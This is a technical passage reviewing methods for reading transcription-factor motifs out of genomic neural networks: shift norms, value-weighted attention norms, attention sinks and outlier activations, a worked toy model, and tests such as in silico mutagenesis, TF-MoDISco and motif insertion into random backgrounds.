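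The shift norm does not show what the change in the hidden state means. A substitution that creates a motif has exactly the same shift norm as the reverse substitution that destroys it. The norm is also almost never zero, because a different base or token enters the network as a different vector even where the model has learned nothing about the site. Making the same substitution in shuffled flanking DNA gives a rough estimate of how much of the norm comes from this difference in input. In models with byte-pair encoding, one substitution can also move the token boundaries, and then the two inputs no longer have matching positions to compare.

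Scoring every base this way takes as many altered sequences as full *in silico* mutagenesis, which measures the effect on the prediction directly. For a sequence-to-function model, the shift norm is therefore mainly useful for studying a particular layer. It is more useful in genomic language models, which make no functional predictions.

The largest published use of the shift norm on DNA is in language models. In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) took 8,008 single-base variants from ClinVar, a public database of human variants and their reported effects on health. They computed the shift norm at each variant's token in every layer of NT-v2 (which fills in hidden tokens) and Evo 2 (which predicts the next base). They used the norms to classify the variants.

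In NT-v2, the norm from one middle layer beat the usual baseline by 0.049 AUROC, or about five more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred. The baseline averages the last layer's hidden states over tokens, which gives 1,024 numbers. The norm did well for a single number, but the two methods also differ in layer and position. Averaging over tokens dilutes a local change, so part of the gain may come from reading the variant's own token. The shift norm of that token in the last layer would be a fairer comparison. In Evo 2, the 4,096-number average was competitive even with the shift norms of all layers combined.

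The study also shows how much the choice of layer depends on the question. In both models, the layer whose norm classified variants best on its own was near the middle. But when Cho and colleagues removed layers one at a time from a classifier that used them all, performance fell most without a fairly shallow layer in NT-v2 and a deep one in Evo 2. These results don't test motif recovery, because many of the disease-causing variants in ClinVar change a protein or disrupt splicing, and a score can separate them from harmless ones without locating any transcription factor sites.

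*GDTR*, a companion study by Cho, Kang and colleagues, comes closer to short patterns. It finds the layer at which each base's hidden state in Evo 2 settles, meaning that it stops changing much relative to the final one. Splice sites settled about two layers earlier than introns and coding sequence, with an effect size (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.43. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a random splice site settles earlier than a random comparison base only 62% of the time. For enhancer-like regions the effect size was 0.19, which gives 55%. Changing the GT at the centre of a splice donor site made the site settle later, while shuffling the DNA around the GT made it settle 3.18 layers earlier. A score computed at one position can therefore depend heavily on the neighbouring bases.

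### The norm of an attention-weighted value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure how much one position contributes to another through attention. The output of a head at position i is a sum of vectors αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x is the position's input to the attention layer, W_V and b_V produce its value vector, and W_O converts the value to the width of the hidden state. The value-weighted norm is

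‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

The matrix version in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) multiplies each column of the attention matrix by the norm of f for that position. Summing over queries then gives position j a score of its column sum times ‖f(xⱼ)‖. In the three-token head from the section on attention, the column sums were 1.8, 0.55 and 0.65. If the norms of f are 0.1, 2 and 1, the scores become 0.18, 1.1 and 0.65, so the token with the most attention scores lowest. The scores also no longer have a fixed total, so bound sequences and controls can have different mean scores. The remaining steps to obtain a motif are the same as for accumulated attention.

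Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that the special tokens CLS and SEP, along with commas and periods, received large attention weights but, with this correction, generally contributed little to the output. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the norm of f was −0.69 for SEP, so the two largely cancelled out, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. The norm of f was also smaller for frequent words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its norm, while the attention weights showed almost no such trend. In a German-to-English translation model, value-weighted norms matched reference word alignments better than the attention weights did.

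*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diffusion language models. An extra token added to serve as an attention sink had a value norm that stayed well below the average for other tokens.

The correction's effect on DNA is harder to predict. Very common words such as "the" add little to a sentence's meaning, so reducing their contribution makes sense. Common DNA tokens include uninformative runs of A, but also pieces of GC boxes and other widespread motifs. If a genomic model shrinks the values of common tokens in the same way, the score may underrate the motifs that occur most often.

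When a layer has several heads, it is better to add their vectors before taking the norm. If one head contributes (1, 0) from a position and another contributes (−1, 0), their norms add up to 2, even though the position contributes nothing in total. The original method also leaves out the previous hidden state, which a layer adds to the output of attention. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the method to include this addition and the normalisation that follows. Even the extended version covers only the attention part of a layer, and its scores are not tied to any particular prediction.

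### Very large activations on uninformative tokens

In many language models, a few tokens have hidden states with far larger norms than all the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how these massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen models. The extreme values occur in only a few channels, which always spike together in almost fixed proportions. One or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream, where they remain until one or more late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, they appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62.

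A single very large channel can determine almost all of a state's norm. If 4,095 of a state's 4,096 channels are at 1 and the other is at 1,000, the norm is 1,002, compared with 64 if every channel were at 1. RMSNorm then shrinks the ordinary channels to about 0.06 and the large one to about 64. Little of what the ordinary channels contained about the token reaches the next block, and Sun and colleagues accordingly find that such tokens have nearly constant normalised states. Ranking positions by raw norm would put these tokens at the top in most layers, although their states contain almost nothing about the input.

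The tokens with the largest norms are often the same ones that act as attention sinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found that in Llama 2 7B the first token's norm jumps at the same layer where other tokens begin to attend to it. But a token's norm and the attention it draws are separable. Scaling up another token's attention output was not enough to make that token a sink, and Sun and colleagues could suppress massive activations by changing the normalisation while the sinks remained. A norm map and an attention map can both highlight the same uninformative token, so their agreement is weak support for a motif. A sink may also be present where the two maps disagree.

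Leaving out the first token may not be enough. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that in image models, high-norm tokens, like attention sinks, can fall on plain background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a classifier that received one such token identified images much more accurately than one that received an ordinary token. The model seems to store information about the whole image in these tokens. If a DNA model does the same in a repeat or a run of As, a high norm there might reflect the GC content of the entire input.

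There is direct evidence of outliers in a genomic language model. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*, wanted to compress DNABERT-2 by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which works badly when a few are much larger than the rest. They built GERM, a version of the model with a modified softmax:

exp(Sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(Sₘ))

The extra 1 lets a head attend to nothing instead of to an attention sink. With three scores of −5, ordinary softmax gives each position a weight of 0.33, while this version gives each 0.007.

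Luo and colleagues report two measures of outliers. Kurtosis describes how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values and is 3 for a normal distribution. The maximum infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any single activation. Task accuracy is the Matthews correlation times 100, averaged over 27 datasets:

| | Average kurtosis | Maximum infinity norm | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
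| DNABERT-2, published weights | 39.7 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| DNABERT-2, retrained for comparison | 270.9 | 61.6 | 59.1 |
| GERM | 21.3 | 10.6 | 59.7 |

The abstract of the proceedings version gives reductions of 92% for kurtosis and 83% for the infinity norm, relative to the retrained model. The reductions are 46% and 80% relative to the published weights, which are the ones most people would interpret. DNABERT-2 has very large activations, but how heavy the tails are depends strongly on the training run. GERM lacks most of the outliers and was as accurate as the retrained model, so the tasks did not require them.

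These figures do not show which DNA has the outliers. An appendix to *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* suggests runs of a single base, tandem repeats and padding, but as an intuition, not a measurement. Results from ordinary transformers may also transfer poorly to models with other kinds of layers, such as Evo 2. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that in language models that mix standard and linear attention, the token with the largest activation changed more often from one layer to the next.

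### No direct test in sequence-to-function models

No published benchmark appears to have tested raw hidden-state norms as motif scores in sequence-to-function models. Anyone using them this way on Enformer or a similar model would first need to show that they work.

The closest test is in *DART-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for genomic language models. It inserted the motifs of 1,443 transcription factors, one at a time, into the centre of 100 shuffled regulatory sequences, and did the same with a shuffled version of each motif. It then averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and measured the cosine distance between this average and that of the same sequence without the insertion. A model was counted as correct if the real motif moved the average further than the shuffled one.

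For the vast majority of motifs, accuracy was between 40% and 60%. Guessing on 100 independent backgrounds would put about 95% of motifs in that range, so the distances contained almost no information about motifs. Yet for most factors, the same models assigned higher probabilities to sequences with the real motif, so they had learned something about these motifs that the distance did not capture.

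Averaging over tokens only partly explains the result, because it dilutes the effects of real and shuffled motifs alike. Inserting a shuffled motif also replaces the bases at the centre, and evidently moves the average about as far as inserting a real one. Norms measured at the motif itself, or in a middle layer, where the ClinVar study found its strongest signal, might still distinguish real motifs from shuffled ones. But a large change in a hidden state is poor evidence of a motif unless a comparable non-motif causes a smaller change.

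### Correcting a norm

Excluding special tokens should come before any other correction, because a few extreme values can distort all later statistics. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that the sinks in a multilingual translation model were language tags and punctuation, wherever they occurred, and could be filtered out by token identity. The equivalent for DNA is to remove special tokens and padding, and to check whether particular sequence tokens, such as AAAAAA, have high norms in every context.

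A percentile cutoff is less suitable. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) treats tokens above the 98th percentile of norms as outliers. This rule flags 2% of tokens even in a model without outliers, and on DNA it might remove the strongest motifs. The dominance ratio used by Li, Jiang and colleagues, which divides a state's largest absolute entry by its average absolute entry, is more specific. The 4,096-channel state with one entry of 1,000 has a ratio of about 800, whereas normally distributed entries would give about 5. Positions with a high ratio still need inspection, since a real motif could also activate a single channel very strongly.

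Standardising the channels stops a few of them from dominating the norm. For each channel c, one computes the mean m and standard deviation t over background positions, then replaces each entry with

z_c = (h_c − m_c) / t_c

and takes the norm of z. Suppose channel 1 has a background mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and channel 2 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The state (600, 0) has a raw norm of 600, and (500, 5) has one of 500. After standardising, their norms are 1 and 5, so the unusual state now ranks first. The drawback is that a nearly silent channel, with a standard deviation of 0.001, can turn tiny fluctuations into large scores. Setting a minimum for t prevents this.

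Standardising also counts correlated channels repeatedly. If ten channels respond to GC content, the score counts GC content ten times. Correcting for the correlations requires the full covariance matrix, which has 524,800 distinct entries for 1,024 channels, so estimating it takes a great many background positions.

Subtracting a matched background addresses composition more directly. Composition strongly affects genomic language models. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) kept the motifs in a set of promoters constant and raised the share of A and T in the background from 30% to 80%. The probability the models assigned to the sequences rose steadily, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compared hidden states from five models with simple counts of short DNA strings on 57 classification tasks, and the hidden states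 did better on only some. Neither study measured norms, but norms could easily vary with composition too.

One can subtract the background from the norms or from the hidden states, and the two methods give different scores. Subtracting the average norm of the controls removes the part of the score that composition and position explain. Subtracting the controls' average hidden state and then taking the norm also detects a change of direction. If the state is (3, 4) and every control has the state (4, 3), the difference in norms is 0, but the norm of the difference is 1.41. The norm of the difference is positive even for ordinary background, because individual controls scatter around their average. Interpreting it therefore requires computing the same score for controls that did not contribute to the average and checking how often they score as high.

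## One small model read by all three methods

Nobody has an answer key for a trained network, so when two methods disagree about one, it is hard to tell which is wrong. The model in this section is invented, and small enough that anyone can work out by hand what each position contributes. It has four positions, each with a hidden state of three channels. The first channel detects GATA sites, the second detects an unrelated motif, and the third is active only at a separator token, which contains no DNA. A single query feeds the output, which is the attention-weighted sum of the first channel:

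y = 0.2·3 + 0.1·0 + 0.1·1 + 0.6·0 = 0.7

| Position | Hidden state | Attention | Raw norm | Value-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATA site | (3, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Second motif | (0, 4, 0) | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weak GATA-like site | (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Separator | (0, 0, 12) | 0.6 | 12 | 0 |

The GATA site therefore contributes 0.6 to the output, the weak site contributes 0.1, and the other two positions contribute nothing.

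DNABERT's vocabulary also includes a separator, as *iEnhancer-ELM* (2022) describes. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) found that attention sinks in language models tend to combine heavy attention, small value vectors and very large hidden states. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports an extreme case in a robot-control model, where a start token received 78% of the attention in one layer but had a value norm of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for language tokens.

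### What each method finds

Raw norms rank the separator first and the second motif next, although neither position contributes anything. Attention also ranks the separator first, followed by the GATA site, and gives the second motif the same score as the weak site.

The rankings by raw norm and by attention have a rank correlation of 0.63 with each other, and of −0.74 and −0.06 respectively with the true contributions. Four positions are too few for these correlations to have much statistical weight, but they show that two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Without the separator, the correlation with the true contributions rises to 0.87 for attention. For raw norms it is still −0.5, because they rank the second motif above the GATA site.

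The filter-maximising method can treat each channel as a filter and run the model on many sequences that contain these sites. The first channel yields a clean GATA motif. At a threshold of 50% of the maximum, a window needs an activation of 1.5, so the weak site is excluded even though it contributes a seventh of the output. The second channel yields the second motif. The third yields nothing, because the separator has no bases to collect. The method correctly finds two motifs that activate the model's channels, but their logos don't show that only one affects the output.

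The value-weighted norms equal the contributions. Only the first channel enters the sum, so each position's value is its entry in that channel. Multiplying these values by the attention weights gives 0.6, 0, 0.1 and 0.

### Two ways to take a position out

Intervening in the model confirms these contributions, but the result depends on the intervention. One option is to set a position's hidden state to zero and keep every attention weight fixed. Another is to remove the position and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* uses both kinds of intervention on its start token. In the toy model they give these outputs, compared with 0.7 for the intact model:

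| Position | State set to zero, attention fixed | Position removed, attention rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| GATA site | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Second motif | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Weak GATA-like site | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Separator | 0.7 | 1.75 |

Setting the separator's state to zero changes nothing, but removing it raises the output to 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. A token with no motif and no contribution of its own can therefore still set the scale of the output. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a formula. If the sink's value is zero, then

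output = (1 − attention to the sink) × output without the sink

which here is 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. The first factor works like a gate on the whole head.

If the separator receives 0.8 of the attention in another sequence and the other weights shrink in proportion, the output falls to 0.35 and the contribution of the same GATA site falls to 0.3. Such gates can depend on the type of input. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but, on Wikipedia text, attends mostly to a sink. If a DNA model had a similar head, a motif could score higher in promoters than in enhancers only because the sink received less attention in promoters.

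Removing a position with weight αⱼ and contribution cⱼ changes the output from y to (y − cⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ). The output stays the same only if the position's value equals y. Removing the second motif therefore raises the output to 0.78, even though that motif's value is zero.

Mutating the DNA differs from both interventions because the mutated position stays in the sequence and receives a new attention weight. If background DNA with a value of zero replaces the GATA site and receives no more attention than the site did, the output will be between 0.1 and 0.125.

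Some newer language models replace the sink token with a learned constant in the softmax denominator, similar to the extra 1 in GERM. In the toy model, exponentiated scores of 2, 1, 1 and 6 would give the four attention weights. Replacing the separator with a constant of 6 in the denominator leaves the other three weights and the output unchanged. The GATA site then ranks first by attention, but the head still has a gate, though no token represents it.

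Adding this kind of correction late in training may not remove all the outliers. *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* also tested a version of DNABERT-2 that switched to GERM's softmax only for the last 40,000 training steps. The switch roughly halved the largest activation but lowered kurtosis by only 7%.

### Why value-weighted norms succeed here

The toy model has one attention layer with one head, and its output is the sum of the values, none of which is negative. Real networks rarely meet these conditions.

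Norms lose the sign of a contribution. If the separator had a value of −0.5, it would contribute −0.3 and lower the output to 0.4. Its value-weighted norm would be 0.3, which would rank it above the weak GATA-like site without showing that it acts in the opposite direction.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found this kind of opposition in Llama 3.1 8B. The first token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and shrinking them made the model's predictions worse. But Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value to zero causes negligible loss. Both results could hold if the effect is real but small. Either way, treating the value as exactly zero is a simplification.

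The contribution weight keeps the sign by measuring how far each position's vector points in the direction of the layer's output o:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (oᵢ · f(xⱼ)) / ‖oᵢ‖²

These weights add up to 1. With the negative separator, they are 1.5 for the GATA site, 0 for the second motif, 0.25 for the weak site and −0.75 for the separator.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures on language models by removing the tokens that each ranked highest or lowest. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, value-weighted norms did less well, and raw attention did worst. The test favours measures that include values, because it removed tokens by setting their values to zero. It also never removed sinks, so it did not test how well the measures capture a gate.

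The direction of a value vector mattered more than its length in these models. For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying attention by the value norm raised this to 58%, and multiplying it instead by the cosine similarity with the output raised it to 83%. A positive contribution weight only means that a vector points the same way as the layer's output, which later layers could still convert into a lower prediction.

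Value-weighted norms also don't reflect what happens after the attention layer. Suppose a final layer turns the toy output into max(0, y − 1). The prediction is then 0 with or without the GATA site, but the site's value-weighted norm is still 0.6. Removing the separator would raise the prediction to 0.75.

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends norm-based analysis to the feed-forward part of a layer. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries each token's vector through every layer to the classification head, which gives the token a signed score for each class. On language tasks, DecompX identified important tokens better than earlier vector-based and gradient-based methods.

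DecompX handles an activation function by multiplying each token's share of the input by the ratio of the function's output to its input. In the toy model's final layer, the input is −0.3 and the output is 0, so every position gets a score of 0. These scores are correct for this sequence, but they don't show that a somewhat stronger GATA site would produce a positive prediction.

### The methods side by side

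| | Filter-maximising method | Accumulated attention | Raw hidden-state norm | Value-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Which windows activate a filter most | How much attention a position receives | The overall size of a position's activations | The size of the vector that attention carries from a position |
| Resolution | An exact window in the first layer, a wider one in later layers | One token or bin (128 bases in Enformer) | One base, token or bin, depending on the layer | One token or bin |
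| Architectures | Networks with convolutional filters | Networks with attention layers | Any network with hidden states | Networks with attention layers |
| Cost | One run per sequence, plus collecting windows | One run per sequence, with memory that grows as the square of the number of positions | One run per sequence | As for attention, plus the value vectors |
| Link to the output | None, unless contributions weight the windows | None | None | Through one attention layer, without the sign |
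| Typical false result | A fragment, a blend of two motifs, or a motif with no effect on the output | An attention sink | A token with one huge channel, or a motif with no effect on the output | A contribution that later layers cancel, or a repressive motif that looks activating |

### What a disagreement suggests

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, and found that 86% used only one interpretation method. They recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, comparing them with random scores, and stopping if the methods strongly disagree.

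Stopping makes sense for output attributions, which all try to measure how each base affects a prediction. Filters, attention and norms measure different things, so a disagreement between them can help to locate the problem:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and raw norm are high, but the value-weighted norm is near zero | An attention sink | See whether the position also scores high in shuffled sequences, then remove it and rescale attention to measure its gating effect |
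| A filter yields a motif and the raw norm is high at its sites, but the value-weighted norm is near zero | This attention layer does not pass the motif on | Look at other heads, other layers and skip connections |
| A filter yields a motif, but attention and norms are ordinary at its sites | The signal is in one head or channel and averaging hides it, or later layers do not use the filter | Examine heads and channels separately, and confirm any finding on new sequences |
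| The value-weighted norm is high, but no filter yields a matching motif | The filters hold fragments, or the hidden state contains information from elsewhere | Collect windows from a later convolution, and randomise the flanking DNA |
| A motif's value-weighted norm differs between two classes of sequence | The motif's own attention or value differs, or a sink receives more attention in one class | Recompute the scores with the sink removed and attention rescaled |
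| The value-weighted norm is high, but deleting the motif does not change the prediction | Later layers cancel the signal, the output is below a threshold or saturated, or another copy compensates | Use a signed method that reaches the output, and delete all copies together |

In a model such as DNABERT, which normalises after each block, the first pattern can appear without the high raw norm.

### Choosing a method

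The filter-maximising method is the natural choice for finding which short patterns an early layer detects, because it is the only one of the three that collects and aligns the bases itself. For finding what an attention layer passes on, value-weighted norms are better than raw attention, and contribution weights are probably better still. Raw norms are mainly useful for spotting outlier tokens. A single run of the model can produce all of these scores, so there is little reason to compute only one.

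People who design their own network to read motifs from its attention should keep early pooling small. Jabeen and Ben-Hur pooled over at most four positions so that the attention layer would receive accurate locations. Exponential activations can then help keep the first-layer filters readable.

Finding which bases drive a particular prediction requires output attribution or *in silico* mutagenesis, not the three methods compared here. Even attribution and mutagenesis may not locate a short motif precisely. Zhou and colleagues included the transcription factor GATA1 in their benchmark because its motif is only about six bases long. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the highest-scoring stretch typically covered only 20% to 40% of the annotated GATA1 site for four of the five methods tested, and almost none of it for the fifth.

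## Testing whether a recovered motif affects the prediction

A motif built from filter windows, attention or norms is only a candidate until an intervention shows that the prediction depends on it. Interventions can take thousands of model runs per motif, so it is efficient to start with tests that eliminate many candidates at once:

1. Repeat the recovery on retrained networks and on an untrained one.
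2. Repeat it on matched control sequences.
3. Destroy the motif where it occurs in real sequences.
4. Insert it into many random backgrounds and average the change in the prediction.
5. Vary its position, spacing and strand.
6. Check whether base composition or a bias of the experiment could explain the effect.

### Retrained networks, an untrained network and controls

Retraining from new random weights removes patterns that depend on one starting point. If each network independently had a 5% chance of yielding a false match to any given JASPAR profile, a single network would falsely match about 51 of the 1,019 vertebrate profiles on average, but the expected number of profiles with a false match in at least four of five networks would be only about 0.03. In practice the errors are not independent, because all five networks learn from the same data, including its repeats and experimental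 artefacts.

A network's accuracy doesn't show whether it needs this check. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022), Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks on synthetic sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 with an AUROC of at least 0.97. For each one, they divided the average attribution score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy on test sequences. The networks also differed in their activation functions and training methods, so starting weights explain only part of the variation.

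An untrained copy of the network shows how many filters match known motifs without training. A first-layer filter with random weights still has a highest-scoring sequence, so its top windows can produce a sharp logo. If 20 of a trained network's 64 filters match a known motif and 12 of the untrained network's filters do, training accounts for roughly eight matches, but the counts do not identify which eight. Matched control sequences provide a second baseline, since a pattern found as often in them as in the positive sequences may just be common in DNA.

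### *In silico* mutagenesis

*In silico* mutagenesis (ISM) changes one base at a time and records the change in the prediction f:

Δ(i, b) = f(x with base b at position i) − f(x)

The full version, saturation mutagenesis, tests every possible point mutation. It needs three altered copies of the sequence per base, so 60 for a 20-base candidate site and about 3 million for AlphaGenome's whole input. If the original prediction is 2.0 and the three substitutions at a position give predictions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average change is −1.6. A binding site typically appears as several neighbouring positions with large changes. *Deep mendelian randomization* uses an ensemble of networks to compute these effects and estimate their uncertainty.

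ISM measures changes in a single number, so when a model predicts a signal along the sequence, whether ISM detects a motif can depend on how that signal is reduced to one number. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes a CA repeat in fruit fly DNA that lowers predicted accessibility over about 50 bases and raises it on either side. Replacing 712 of these repeats with random bases flattened the dip but barely changed the total predicted signal, so ISM on the total would miss many of them.

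The scale used to measure the effect also matters. If a site adds 4 to the log-odds of binding, destroying it lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12 when the log-odds start at 2, but only from 0.9997 to 0.98 when they start at 8. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this problem because the change is 4 in both cases.

Single substitutions can also fail to reveal redundant sites. If a prediction depends on the stronger of two identical sites, weakening either one leaves the prediction unchanged. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* points out that the number of combinations grows rapidly as more bases are changed together. For a 600-base input, testing every pair of substitutions would require 1.6 million altered sequences.

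### Clustering attributions into motifs with TF-MoDISco

ISM and other output attributions score the bases of one sequence at a time. TF-MoDISco, the subject of Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, combines the scores from many sequences into motifs. Because the scores reflect the whole network, two filters that each detect half a motif can still contribute to one pattern. The main steps are:

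1. Add up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence.
2. Set a threshold by comparing these sums with sums from shuffled sequences or from a fitted noise distribution.
3. Take the highest-scoring window in a sequence and extend it on both sides to form a "seqlet". Discard windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeat until none remain.
4. Compare the seqlets at different alignments and in both orientations, and cluster the similar ones.
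5. Align and average the seqlets in each cluster. Split clusters that contain two patterns, and merge clusters that hold the same one.

The resulting motif can show the average contribution of each base as well as its frequency. To compare two seqlets with scores x and y, the fourth step uses

similarity = Σ sign(xᵢyᵢ) · min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|)

The scores (2, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1) have a similarity of (1 + 1 − 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer this measure to correlation because one very large score can dominate a correlation.

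Two default settings affect what the method can find. In the version described, at least 3% of windows pass the threshold, even if fewer stand out from the noise. Even meaningless scores can therefore yield seqlets, so an untrained network is a useful control here too. The method also breaks up clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets, so it can miss a rare motif.

### Destroying the motif in real sequences

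Replacing a motif with random sequence tests whether the motif is necessary for the prediction. A single replacement may create another binding site by accident, so it is better to try several random sequences at each site and average the predictions. Replacing an equally long stretch elsewhere in the same sequence, at a similar distance from the centre, provides a control. If replacing the motif lowers the prediction by 1.2 and the control replacement lowers it by 0.3, the effect specific to the motif is about 0.9.

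Ferenc and colleagues' software for planting motifs can also mask existing sites with chosen bases or Ns. Random bases are usually safer, because a run of Ns may be unlike anything in the training data.

The same experiment can also test the method that found the motif. If accumulated attention tracks importance, destroying the GATA sites that receive the most attention should lower the prediction more than destroying sites that match the motif equally well but receive little attention. If destroying either group has the same effect, attention may have helped find the motif, but it does not show where the motif matters. The same comparison can be used for filter activations and norms.

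### Inserting the motif into random backgrounds

Adding a motif to sequences that lack it tests whether it is sufficient to change the prediction. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, describe this test as global importance analysis:

importance = E[f(x) | pattern at position i] − E[f(x)]

E is an average over random sequences, which cancels out the influence of whatever else each one contains. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, motivate the method by noting that explanations can vary substantially from one sequence to the next. With N backgrounds, the estimate is

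(1 / N) · Σ [f(xₙ with the pattern at i) − f(xₙ)]

Using the same backgrounds with and without the motif makes the estimated effect more precise. Suppose predictions have a standard deviation of 1 across backgrounds, and the predictions with and without the motif have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the estimated effect is then 0.01 for 1,000 backgrounds, compared with 0.045 for two separate sets of 1,000.

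*TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of transcription factor binding in plants, applied the test to motifs from TF-MoDISco. It inserted the best-matching sequence for each motif at five positions in 1,000 negative sequences and averaged the change in predicted binding. It also inserted all 24 single-base mutants of one such sequence, GCACGTGC, which shows how much each base matters outside its natural context. Inserting only the best match doesn't measure the effect of weaker sites, but sampling many sites from the PWM would.

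Inserting a motif also changes the base composition and overwrites part of the background, so each motif needs a shuffled version as a control. If the motif raises the prediction by 0.8 and the shuffled version raises it by 0.3, only 0.5 of the increase depends on the order of the bases.

The backgrounds can be random sequences with realistic base frequencies at each position, shuffled real sequences, or real sequences from the negative class. Koo and Ploenzke warn that backgrounds that differ too much from the experimental data can give misleading results. An effect that appears in both shuffled and real backgrounds is therefore more convincing than one that appears in only one of them.

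A motif can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient. McAnany and colleagues trained a network on binding data from mouse stem cells. At one enhancer, the binding it predicted for the transcription factor Nanog depended on a nearby Oct4-Sox2 motif as well as on Nanog's own motifs. Nanog needs chromatin that is already open, and Oct4 and Sox2 can open it. Inserting only Nanog's motif into random DNA might therefore have little effect on the prediction.

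### Position, spacing and strand

To test whether two motifs interact, one inserts them together at distance d and subtracts their separate effects:

interaction(d) = importance(A and B at distance d) − importance(A) − importance(B)

If A alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds, B alone adds 0.4, and both together add 1.5 at a distance of 10 bases, the interaction is 0.6. If both together add 0.9 at a distance of 100 bases, the interaction is zero.

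These experiments can also expose fragments posing as partners, such as CAC and GTG, which would affect the prediction only when directly adjacent.

Koo and Ploenzke describe experiments of this kind on BPNet, in which a nearby second Nanog motif strongly increased predicted Nanog binding. Experiments that removed motifs from real sequences showed a periodicity of 10.5 bases, which matches one turn of the DNA helix. Testing distances only in steps of 10 or 11 bases could hide this pattern.

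ResidualBind is a network for proteins that bind RNA. One of these proteins, VTS1, prefers GCUGG in the loop of a hairpin, a stretch of RNA that folds back on itself. When the motif was inserted into designed hairpins, it had a significant effect on the prediction in the loop, so the network had learned something about the surrounding structure.

A single motif's effect can also depend on its position. McAnany and colleagues inserted the motif of the yeast factor Abf1 at every position around the gene *RER2*. Their model predicts the locations of nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA wraps around. At one position, the insertion mostly changed the predicted nucleosomes to its left, but 120 bases further along it mostly changed those to its right, a reversal that averaging over positions would have hidden.

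To test whether strand matters, one inserts the motif's reverse complement at the same place. If the model predicts binding and the protein can bind in either orientation, the motif and its reverse complement should have similar effects on the prediction in random DNA. A large difference may mean that the network learned one orientation better than the other. The test is uninformative for a palindrome such as CACGTG, which is its own reverse complement.

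### Sensitivity to base composition

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, which found that genomic language models favour AT-rich backgrounds, also separates the effect of composition from that of position. It uses 650 sequences, each 100 bases long, modelled on or taken from *E. coli* promoters. In some, a mutation weakens the promoter, and added elements, including an AT-rich one, compensate for it. Scrambled controls keep the same composition but move the AT-rich element to a position where it cannot compensate for the mutation.

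HyenaDNA gave the compensated sequence a higher probability than the weakened one in 63% of comparisons, but a higher probability than the scrambled one in only 48%. None of the five language models exceeded 52% against scrambled sequences. A PWM-based model with about 100 parameters and the correct layout built in reached 98%. The task is therefore solvable, though this result does not show that a model could learn the layout from DNA alone.

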